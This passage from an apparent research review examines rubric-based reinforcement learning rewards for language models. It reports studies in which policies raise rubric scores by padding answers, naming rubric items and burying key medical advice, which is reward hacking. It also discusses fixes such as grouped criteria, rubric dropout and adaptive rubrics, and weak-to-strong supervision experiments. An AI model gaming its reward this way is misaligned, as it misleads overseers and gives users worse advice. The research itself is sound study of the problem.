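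$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's total weight and the product runs over the other criteria in the group.

Suppose three criteria are worth 10 points each out of 100, and the policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and the decisive one 20% of the time. Under the weighted sum, going from 90% to 100% on an easy criterion adds 1 point, the same as going from 20% to 30% on the decisive one. If the three form a group that earns its 30 points only when all are met, and the policy meets each independently, the first improvement adds 0.54 points and the second adds 2.43, so training rewards progress on the decisive criterion much more.

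The study also tested these incentives without training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points on average. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A simple paraphrase raised it by 1.1, a larger change than either serious fault caused.

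Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them removed the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. This counts against the compensation explanation, because a policy that loses so few points has little to make up. Some answers may have repeated the recommendation elsewhere. If they didn't, the rubric or the verifier gave little credit for it, which is closer to Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave important things out.

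### Which changes reduced the loss

The study then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward. For each trained model, the table gives the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
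| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added on answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric: groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones (about 9,800 characters versus 6,800) but scored almost 10 points higher. Length may still have contributed, since both sets of answers were much longer than the original model's, which had 3,000 characters.

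The strongest KL penalty for drift preserved most of the original model's appropriateness, but coverage rose by less than 2 points, so the model had learned little. Weaker penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9.

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group fail. For the patient in the car accident, the 32 criteria become four groups, worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. The first group covers emergency care and fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

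This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary rubric training had lost, without reducing coverage. Appropriateness was still far below the original model's, partly because ProRubric adds up the group scores, so extra material can still raise the total. Requiring every criterion to hold may not be essential, since a single overall rating of the unchanged checklist did just as well.

The added criterion complicates the study's claim that only the way of combining criteria matters. It requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum still in place, while grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9. Some improvement was likely because the test measures nearly the same qualities as this criterion. Still, the result shows that writing down a missing requirement can help about as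 much as changing how the criteria are combined. The criterion's large weight, between a sixth and a third of the total, may be why it helped more than the general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from different ways of weighting and combining criteria when a rubric was used only to evaluate answers. This can be compatible with the training results, because two formulas can rank ordinary answers in much the same way and still reward different behaviour once a policy has had hundreds of training steps to find the easiest ways to raise its score.

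Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. When the team trained the model to imitate answers from RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six, appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The rubrics did not cause the same damage when they were used only to choose among finished answers. But imitation lowered the model's GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0, while rubric training raised it.

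Stricter ways of combining criteria also make a good answer lose more points when it is wrongly failed on a criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also argues that extra criteria can offset essential ones in a weighted sum, and its reward drops to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. Under that rule, answer B to the bicarbonate question would score 0 instead of 0.77, because it misses the dose labelled essential. ProRubric carries a similar risk. In the car accident example, the group worth 36 points fails if the answer doesn't mention CT scans of both regions, so an answer that sensibly left the choice of scan to the examining doctor would lose all 36. These methods are safest for criteria that have already been checked by looking for better answers that fail them and finding none.

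### Results in other fields

Rubric training didn't make everything worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model for each field and tested it on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (dialogue) | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
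| ResearchQA | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| MedQA | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 |

GPQA-Diamond and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, are the best measures of knowledge here because they have answer keys. MedQA scores fell only slightly, and barely at all with the 8-billion-parameter model (69.0 to 68.9). The trained medical model therefore seems to have kept most of its medical knowledge while giving less appropriate advice. The rise on GPQA-Diamond is less certain for the smaller model, because one of the three runs ended at 39.4, below the original score.

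Writing improved on every measure, including blind comparisons without a rubric, where two judges almost always preferred the trained model. The study doesn't establish why, but one possibility it raises is that a writing model works new material into the text, while a medical model adds it at the end.

In science, the same two judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in 1.2% of the pairs where it had a clear preference, and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete and more repetitive, and the judges seem to have weighted these qualities differently. Relying on either judge alone would have given a clear result that might be wrong.

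Human judges have also seen gains. In the study by Goel and colleagues, machine learning experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans and rated them as sounder, in addition to judging them against the criteria. Mehta and colleagues looked for reward hacking in their Qwen3-4B model, trained on human-written rubrics, and found no systematic loss of quality. But they only inspected a sample of answers from before and after training. Blind comparisons of overall quality would have been a stronger check.

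The evidence of losses also comes only from small policies. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only with the weak verifier, and used those runs to study verifier errors. A stronger model might cover more of a rubric without burying the main advice, but it might also be better at finding easy rubric points.

### What the losses mean for the two readings

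The necessary-condition reading implies that a rubric at worst stops helping a strong model. The medical results are evidence against that implication, because qualities the rubric doesn't mention can get worse as the policy adds material to meet the criteria it does mention.

Checking criteria one at a time therefore isn't enough. A short answer about a baby's fever may be improved by adding a warning sign, a sentence about fluids or a note on measuring temperature. If so, the criterion for each addition passes when checked alone. But an answer with 30 such additions can be worse than the short one, because a frightened parent has to search it for the instruction to go to hospital. Rubric authors also need to read an answer that meets every criterion and ask whether they would want to give it to someone.

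A policy can end up below its rubric authors in this way even if they know what a good answer looks like. In the first study, Gemini 3 Pro had helped write RubricHub's criteria and was also on the panel. When it judged without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's medical answers on 72.4% of prompts. It could recognise the problem when it compared answers, but the rubrics it had helped write didn't contain enough of its knowledge to prevent it.

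The results provide much less evidence about the target reading. Neither study measured whether answers became more like the rubric authors' own or whether good alternatives became rarer. The answers moved toward the items on the list, but a physician wouldn't have written an answer that repeats itself for 10,000 characters. The comparisons were with the original small model's answers, so they don't show what happens to a treatment recommendation better than the one the rubric authors had in mind.

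## Changing a rubric to leave room for better answers

If the rubric authors reword a criterion to state its purpose, training stops penalizing a better answer. But if every answer in a group earns full marks, training doesn't favor the better one either. Requiring several criteria to hold together doesn't help, because an excellent answer and a sound one can both satisfy them all. To take a policy beyond the authors' own knowledge, a rubric has to score some answers higher for qualities they didn't list. Knowledge of those qualities might come from experts who look again, another model, retrieved documents or the policy's own answers.

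### Telling excellent answers from good ones

How much harm a reward's mistakes do depends on where they occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, rank the original policy's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and suppose that the reward puts some of them in the wrong order. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original policy. The average true rank of the trained policy's answers is then

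$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,p(u)\,du$$

where $u$ is the rank that the reward gives an answer and $t(u)$ is its true rank. The weight $p(u)$, which is how often the trained policy writes answers of rank $u$, grows in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. The exponential makes the top of the scale dominate. With $\beta = 0.1$, answers that the reward places in the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and answers in the bottom half make up less than 1%.

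Suppose the reward ranks the best 30% of answers backwards and everything else correctly. As $\beta$ shrinks and training pushes harder, the average answer climbs to about the 78th percentile of the original policy's answers, then falls back toward the 70th. If the reward instead ranks only the worst 30% backwards, the average still approaches the 100th percentile. The theorem excludes ties, but a similar calculation covers a rubric that gives the best 30% the same top score. The policy then samples those answers in their original proportions, so the average approaches the 85th percentile, which is half as far from the 100th as when the reward ranks them backwards.

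In an idealised version of the cap, the rubric authors' answer is at the 70th percentile of a strong policy's answers, and the rubric gives higher scores to answers closer to it. Training hard on that rubric brings the policy back to the authors' level. If the policy is weak and even its best answers are worse than the authors', the same rubric may rank all its answers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore refine rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone. The method uses it to score a pool of answers, then asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two and how the rubric should change. These steps can be repeated several times. In one medical example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.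 Only one answer met it, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Adding imaging would improve the other answer too, so this criterion is probably safe. Another new criterion gives a point for noting which other nerves the clot may affect, which seems more likely to encourage padding.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process. The table gives the medical results. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The HealthBench scores use physicians' criteria.

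| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined with four pairs from a varied set of strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

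GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the judge couldn't affect the results, but it makes the HealthBench column more convincing. Models trained on the first rubric peaked early and then got worse on both measures, while the decline came much later with the most refined rubrics. Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave only 25.8% and about 30 points, so training on criteria drawn from strong answers improved the model more than copying such answers did.

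The method mainly steers a model toward better answers by separating answers that had tied. It can also remove pressure toward worse answers, since GPT-4.1 may rewrite or delete criteria, but that happened less often. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes to the medical rubrics, 5.6% broadened a criterion to accept more than one approach. Another 6.2% replaced vague language with specific requirements, and 16.7% added requirements for explicit statements or justifications. An excellent answer can fail a specific requirement taken from a different excellent answer, just as it can fail one taken from an expert's reference answer.

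Even the refined rubrics often failed to identify the better answer. On pairs of answers written by Qwen3-8B, the first rubric gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred 40.3% of the time, and the most refined rubric did so 47.9% of the time. The remaining cases include ties as well as wrong choices, so these figures don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

All the new knowledge here comes from other models. That works for a small policy, and the best one in the table still lost about two thirds of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. A frontier policy has few or no stronger models to learn from, so its rubrics would have to improve in some other way.

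### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the criteria as written but ignores a random share of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. It always keeps at least three, and it scores every answer in a group on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only on the steps that use that criterion.

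When no rubric criteria were dropped, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, all of these answers ran to the length limit. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 late in training, compared with 0.347 when half the criteria were dropped. Medical answers showed the same pattern with a smaller difference. Higher entropy is useful if some of the varied answers are better, but it doesn't show that any are.

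Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in the training, scored the answers on benchmarks with other rubrics. Late in training, the model averaged 50.4 on ResearchQA without dropout and 57.4 with it. On a hard set of HealthBench questions, it averaged 28.2 without dropout and 30.1 with it. The best scores at any point in training were closer, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it on ResearchQA, and 31.2 and 31.5 on HealthBench. Dropout therefore mostly prevents a decline, with little sign that it raises the level a model can reach.

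The medical gain could also be chance. At 4 billion parameters, the team ran the medical training with dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, three points above the model trained without dropout, but the other averaged 23.1, no improvement. The seven-point difference in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

Dropout weakens the penalty on an answer that the rubric wrongly marks down, but doesn't reverse it. In the earlier example, three answers recommend the standard drug and one recommends a better, newer drug. If the rubric were longer and all four answers met its other criteria, the better answer would have an advantage of −1.73 whenever the standard-drug criterion counted, and zero whenever that criterion was dropped, because all four answers would then tie. Dropping half the criteria would therefore halve the average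 advantage to −0.87. The better answer would become rare more slowly, which would give someone more time to notice it and correct the rubric.

Repeated criteria reduce even this benefit. One rubric in RubricHub is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria require the answer to say that the injury becomes uncommon after about age 5, and one of these also requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". If a mistaken requirement appears in three criteria, dropping each criterion independently half the time removes all three only about one time in eight. Block Dropout, a variant from the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so it removes the requirement about half the time.

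Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the paper's six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point difference comes from the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs with ordinary dropout. The stronger one scored higher than both Block Dropout runs.

### Adding criteria during training

Experts usually finish a rubric before seeing any of the policy's answers. Three methods add new criteria during training, when there are real answers to compare. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to their experts' science and mathematics rubrics, and to other human-written rubrics for general questions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both the answers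 and the rubrics.

| Method | Who writes the first criteria | Where later criteria come from | What happens to the first criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Human experts and annotators | Differences between the policy's answers and an earlier version's, as described by o3-mini | They stay |
| Shao and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4.1, using retrieved documents | The policy's answers and the documents it found, as described by GPT-4.1 | They stay |
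| Chen and colleagues | The policy | The policy, after training on answers its rubrics barely separated | New rubrics replace them |

In the first method, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers for each prompt and writes about eight new criteria based on useful differences between them. Its instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge, so every new criterion must be based on something in one of the answers. The policy therefore supplies the content of the criteria, and o3-mini selects which differences to reward.

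This can reverse a false rejection without changing the faulty criterion. In the drug example, the three conventional answers score 10 out of 10 and the better one scores 7. Suppose o3-mini adds a criterion with a weight of 4 for explaining why the newer drug suits this patient, and only the better answer meets it. The scores become 10/14 and 11/14, and the better answer's advantage goes from −1.73 to +1.73. Any weight above 3 would put the better answer ahead. But the newer-drug answer has to be in one of the eight pairs, and o3-mini has to identify its merit. If o3-mini rates the standard treatment higher, it may add a criterion that lowers the better answer's score further.

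The limewater example shows how easily this can go wrong, since the supposedly overlooked merit was a false claim. A rule against adding outside knowledge keeps o3-mini's own errors out of the criteria, but an error in an answer can still become a criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct either on the experts' rubrics alone or on those rubrics plus the new criteria. On other expert rubrics, which contained no added criteria, the model scored 33.6 before training, 39.2 with the experts' rubrics alone and 41.5 with the additions. So the new criteria didn't make the model worse at producing what experts wanted. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the corresponding accuracies were 34.7%, 36.2% and 38.1%.

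The gain on general questions is less clear. With the additions, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain.

Shao and colleagues bring in knowledge from outside the models. Before training, GPT-4.1 searches the web and writes criteria from what it finds. During training, its input also includes the policy's answers and their sources. It then adds criteria that reward newly found information and others that penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. If the policy found a recent trial of a better drug that the original search missed, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion for that trial. But any original criterion that names the older drug stays in force, so the new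 one would have to outweigh it.

Basing rubrics on search improved scores modestly. Shao and colleagues trained one intermediate version of the model for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics and averaged its scores on four research benchmarks. The average was 54.7 before training, 55.6 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on search. On HealthBench, training with the rubrics written from memory lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8, while the search-based ones left it almost unchanged at 37.9. Adding criteria during training raised scores by up to 2 more points on average, and the difference grew as training went on.

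Most of the gain remained when Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, replaced GPT-4.1 as the rubric writer and GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. After 1,000 steps, training had raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. The rubric writer therefore doesn't need to know more than the policy, provided it can read several of the policy's answers side by side. Shao and colleagues had already fine-tuned the policy on 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research, but both figures measure gains on top of that.

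Using documents to write a rubric lets it go beyond what any one author knows, up to the limits of the published literature. Documents help less when nobody has published the best answer, or when most of the literature contains the same mistake.

Shao and colleagues limit the number of criteria by dropping added ones on which all the answers score the same and keeping those on which scores vary most. The verifier then doesn't have to mark criteria that give no training signal. But a criterion on which scores vary widely doesn't necessarily favour the better answer. In the drug example, "Names the standard drug" does harm because it separates the four answers.

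Chen and colleagues use no experts, documents or stronger models. Qwen3-8B writes the answers and the rubrics, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applies the rubrics. When a group of clearly different answers receives nearly the same scores, the method treats this as a failure of the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Once enough groups have high and nearly identical scores, it pauses the policy's training and trains the model to write rubrics that separate the stored pairs more clearly. The reward for a new rubric is

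$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ is how far the new rubric places the old winner above the old loser, and $m_{\text{old}}$ is the difference under the old rubric.

This gives the policy a stronger training signal, but the old rubric still determines which answer is favored. If the old rubric scored a conventional answer 0.90 and a better one 0.84, a new rubric that widens that gap to 0.25 gets the full reward of 1, while one that puts the better answer ahead by 0.2 gets −1. If the old scores were equal, a fixed rule decides which answer is preferred. The method can therefore turn a slight or arbitrary preference into a firm one, and it has no way to detect that the preference was mistaken.

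After 500 policy updates, the model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. The best competing method, which alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule, reached 71.3, and training on GPT-4.1's rubrics reached 71.0. So Qwen3-8B's old orderings must have been right often enough to help on tasks like these, most of which have answer keys. These orderings could do more harm on open-ended questions where a strong policy's answers differ mainly in ways its own rubrics measure poorly.

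### Putting expert work at the top of the scale

Most of these methods rely on language models to recognise better answers, but the models can judge badly. In September 2026, researchers at Meta removed a section from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to penalise experts for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and fluency.

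This problem could also affect methods like that of Zhang and colleagues. If GPT-4.1 shares these preferences, comparing strong model-written answers will produce criteria that reward still more coverage. Revisions meant to raise the rubric's standard would then move it toward the judge's preferences.

Meta's method, described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), assumes from the start that expert writing is better than the model's. The researchers take a passage of expert writing and have a model write a competing one from the same context. They then adjust how rubrics are generated until the expert passages score as far above the model's as possible. They train a policy on the resulting rubrics and repeat the process with its improved writing until no rubric scores the expert writing higher. The paper compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce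 convincing fakes while another learns to detect them.

The adjustment worked on a small test. On sections from five held-out papers, the experts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 in seven rounds. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 2,200 sections from 561 papers. On a scale where the human originals score 10, its sections reached 9.60 on the weakest of three learned rubrics. Its story scores rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above the next-best model's 6.8. Its encyclopedia article scores rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

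The human evaluation consists of 38 blind judgments. Researchers who read versions of sections from their own papers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18, and readers of the stories did so 19 times out of 20. These results support the claim that training improved the writing. But none of the judgments compared the model with an expert, so they don't show that the trained model writes as well as experts do, or that the model judges were wrong to prefer the original replacements.

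The method assumes that the experts wrote the better text. This is reasonable when a model turns every introduction into a summary of the whole paper, and the learned rubrics then remove a real incentive to write badly. But if a replacement is clearer than the original, or mentions a limitation that the expert should have mentioned, the method still labels the expert's version as better, so the learned rubrics may penalize the improvement. In the drug example, if the expert passage recommended the standard drug, the method could produce the same criterion that a careful rubric author would reword.

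How often the labels are wrong depends on the policy. If 5% of its passages are better than the experts', 5% of the labels are wrong, and the rubrics will mostly capture real differences in quality. If half are better, the labels are unrelated to quality, but rubric learning will continue as long as some feature separates the policy's passages from the experts'. The method is therefore safest when the policy writes clearly worse than experts, and the labels become less reliable as the policy catches up.

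Even so, it doesn't hold a model strictly to the level of the average expert. A score of 10 represents the human originals, and the scale lets a model score higher if it shows the experts' strengths more consistently than they do. But the rubrics can't reliably reward a strength that the experts' writing lacks.

Experts could supply that missing knowledge by comparing the passages without knowing who wrote them. Each pair would then train the rubrics to favour the passage the experts preferred, rather than always their colleague's. This would stop the method from treating a better passage as worse merely because a model wrote it, but it would cost far more than using authorship as the label and would still miss improvements that the experts fail to recognise.

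## Designing an experiment that separates the two readings

An experiment can separate the two readings only on questions that the policy can already answer better than the rubric authors can. On these questions, the readings imply different results on four measures.

| Measure | If the criteria are necessary conditions | If the criteria are targets |
|---|---|---|
| How often better-than-author answers fail criteria | Almost never | Often, mainly on criteria that state the authors' own conclusions |
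| How often the policy still gives correct answers the authors didn't know | At least as often as before training | Less and less often as training continues |
| Blind comparison with the authors' answers | The policy can win even where the authors were wrong | The policy wins by being thorough and consistent, but not where the authors were wrong |
| Effect of author skill on the trained policy | Small, as long as the authors know the requirements | Large, because the policy picks up the authors' mistakes |

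Only the first row can be tested without a training run. Anyone who has a collection of answers better than the rubric authors' own can score them with the rubric and count the false rejections. Most rubrics contain criteria of both kinds, so real results will usually fall between the two columns.

### Why a rising rubric score fits both readings

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, one of which names an older drug. A policy that always recommends a better, newer drug can score at most 95%, while one that has switched to the older drug can score 100%. If both policies' average scores rise from 50% to 90%, those averages don't distinguish the policy that still recommends the better drug from the one that dropped it.

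Held-out criteria, which experts write for testing and keep out of training, don't solve this if the same experts wrote both sets. They will have written the older drug into the test criteria too. The experiment needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on what those experts believed.

### Rubrics written from superseded guidelines

Medical guidelines change, so a model may have been trained on a newer recommendation than the one a rubric's authors had in mind. An experiment can create this mismatch deliberately and use the newer guideline to judge whether the model's answer or the rubric is correct.

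1. Choose guideline revisions where following the new recommendation means departing from the old one.
2. Question the untrained policy about each revision, and keep those where it reliably gives the new recommendation.
3. Have some authors write rubrics from the old guideline and others from the new one, for the same patient questions.
4. Train one copy of the policy on each set of rubrics, with identical settings.
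5. Give both copies new patient questions and count how often they still give the recommendations that the policy knew at the start.

Much of the material for this experiment already exists. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions, each with the old and the new recommendation. Of these, 541 are additions on points the old guideline didn't cover. A rubric based on the old guideline would probably give no credit for an added recommendation, but wouldn't usually penalise it. Replacements and changes of dose are more likely to conflict with the rubric. Comparing the two groups would show whether a policy drops knowledge that the rubric omits or only knowledge that the rubric contradicts.

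The second step needs care because a model's training cutoff is a poor guide to what it knows. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions whose options include a current recommendation, an outdated one and two that were never right. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Qwen2.5-7B chose the current recommendation 59.6% of the time, the outdated one 23.8% and one of the two that were never right 16.1%. If it guesses evenly when it doesn't know, about 8 points of the 59.6 are lucky guesses. That would leave roughly 370 recommendations it knows, enough for a useful experiment. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order, would help identify them.

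Rubric authors shouldn't be told to name particular treatments. A criterion that demands the old treatment will discourage the new one, so requiring such criteria wouldn't help separate the two readings. The open question is how often authors write them unprompted. Some might write "names drug X", and others "recommends a treatment suited to the patient's kidney function", which a response recommending a newer drug could also meet.

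Rubric authors who don't know the new guideline are also hard to find. Physicians can't forget it, and a language model may have learned it in training even if its prompt contains only the old text. Expert rubrics written before a revision would avoid this problem, but there may be few for any one topic.

If the policy trained on old-guideline rubrics stops giving a new recommendation, it may have forgotten the recommendation or may just have learned not to use it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for factual questions, found that training mainly moved probability toward correct answers the model already had but rarely gave. A reward that favours outdated answers might move probability away from correct ones. To check whether the policy still knows the new recommendation, researchers could ask it directly what the current guideline recommends, and sample many answers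 to each patient question instead of one. If the new recommendation still turns up, a corrected rubric could probably restore it.

The experiment also needs to rule out general forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than fine-tuning on example answers, even when both do equally well on the new task. So a rubric-trained policy should keep most of its knowledge on topics the rubrics never mention. If it loses new recommendations mainly where the old rubrics contradict them, that would be strong evidence for the target reading.

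Grading also has to allow for answers that mix old and new advice. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B both the old recommendation and the updated evidence. 90.8% of its answers recognised the change, but only 58.5% included everything that had changed. Another 5.9% of all answers kept outdated content. Two clinicians reviewed 144 incomplete answers and judged 61 of them clinically wrong. The experiment should therefore record separately whether an answer gives the new recommendation, whether it keeps the old one and whether it is clinically correct.

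Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics from old guidelines, and no published study appears to have done so.

### Rubrics written by weaker authors

Another way to put the policy ahead of the authors is to use less skilled authors. This resembles an earlier line of research on weak supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

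1. They trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, including the mistakes.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose weak authors score 60 on a test, a policy trained on their rubrics scores 72, and a policy trained on the true answers scores 80. Then

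$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained policy} - \text{weak authors}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak authors}} = \frac{72-60}{80-60} = 0.6$$

A PGR of 0 means the policy is no better than its supervisors, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the true answers. In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Rewarding it for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, a task closer to what a rubric author does.

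PGR ignores how well the strong model performed before training. If the untrained policy in the example had already scored 75, the PGR would still be 0.6, even though training had made the policy worse. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides a real case, in which the weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6% on five sets of general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on the teacher's labels and 87.0% after training on correct ones. The trained model's PGR works out at 0.97, but the untrained model's would already be 0.78. *Trust Functions* instead measures recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 0.87 for the same training, and a rubric experiment should report both measures.

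The design itself needs a field where answers are checkable but solutions are open-ended, such as physics problems.

1. Recruit authors at several levels, from students to specialists, or use models of different sizes, and test how many of the problems each can solve.
2. Have every author write rubrics for the same problems, without the answer key and with the same time and number of criteria.
3. Train a separate copy of the policy on each author's rubrics, using the same verifier.
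4. Grade the final answers to new problems with the key, which neither the authors nor the verifier has seen.

If the policy's accuracy closely follows the authors', that favours the target reading but isn't conclusive, because weak authors may also leave out important requirements, which would slow the policy's progress without pushing it toward their mistakes. The most informative problems are those in the training set that an author got wrong and the untrained policy got right. Suppose there are 150. If the policy still solves 140 after training, the authors' errors did little damage. If it solves only 60, and most of its wrong answers match the authors', the rubrics have acted as targets.

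Later research has raised PGR on tasks with simple labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task of predicting chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. But when the team adapted one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Anthropic's production training, the improvement was 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. A good result with small models may therefore not carry over to large ones.

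*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) is closer to rubric writing. Weak models wrote critiques of a stronger model's answers, and training on these critiques improved the stronger model. The paper suggests that a weak supervisor may be able to give useful feedback without solving or judging a whole task. A rubric author is in a similar position, except that a critic sees the answer before writing.

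In one of several studies comparing rubric authors of different ability, Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics for HealthBench prompts without reference answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set. The policy scored 31.9% with rubrics by Qwen-7B-Instruct, 32.7% with rubrics by the much larger Qwen-72B-Instruct, and 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o, the best of the six. These differences are small for authors of such different ability, which fits the necessary-condition reading. But the policy was probably too weak to produce many answers better than GPT-4o's, and the test used physicians' criteria instead of an answer key.

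*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) also found that a stronger model's rubrics and grading gave about the same HealthBench results as the policy's own. The paper suggests this may not generalise, because its method trained only on the best and worst answers, which even a weak rubric author can usually tell apart. GRPO uses all the answers in a group, so mistakes in the middle of the ranking would matter more.

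In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) let the rubric writer search for evidence before it wrote criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on its own rubrics scored 57.0 on GPQA and 84.0 on MMLU, which both have answer keys. It scored lower on both when trained on GPT-5's rubrics, though those worked better on research tasks that reward broad coverage. The comparison shows that a weaker model can write useful rubrics, but it doesn't show what happens when the writer lacks the relevant facts, because both writers could look things up.

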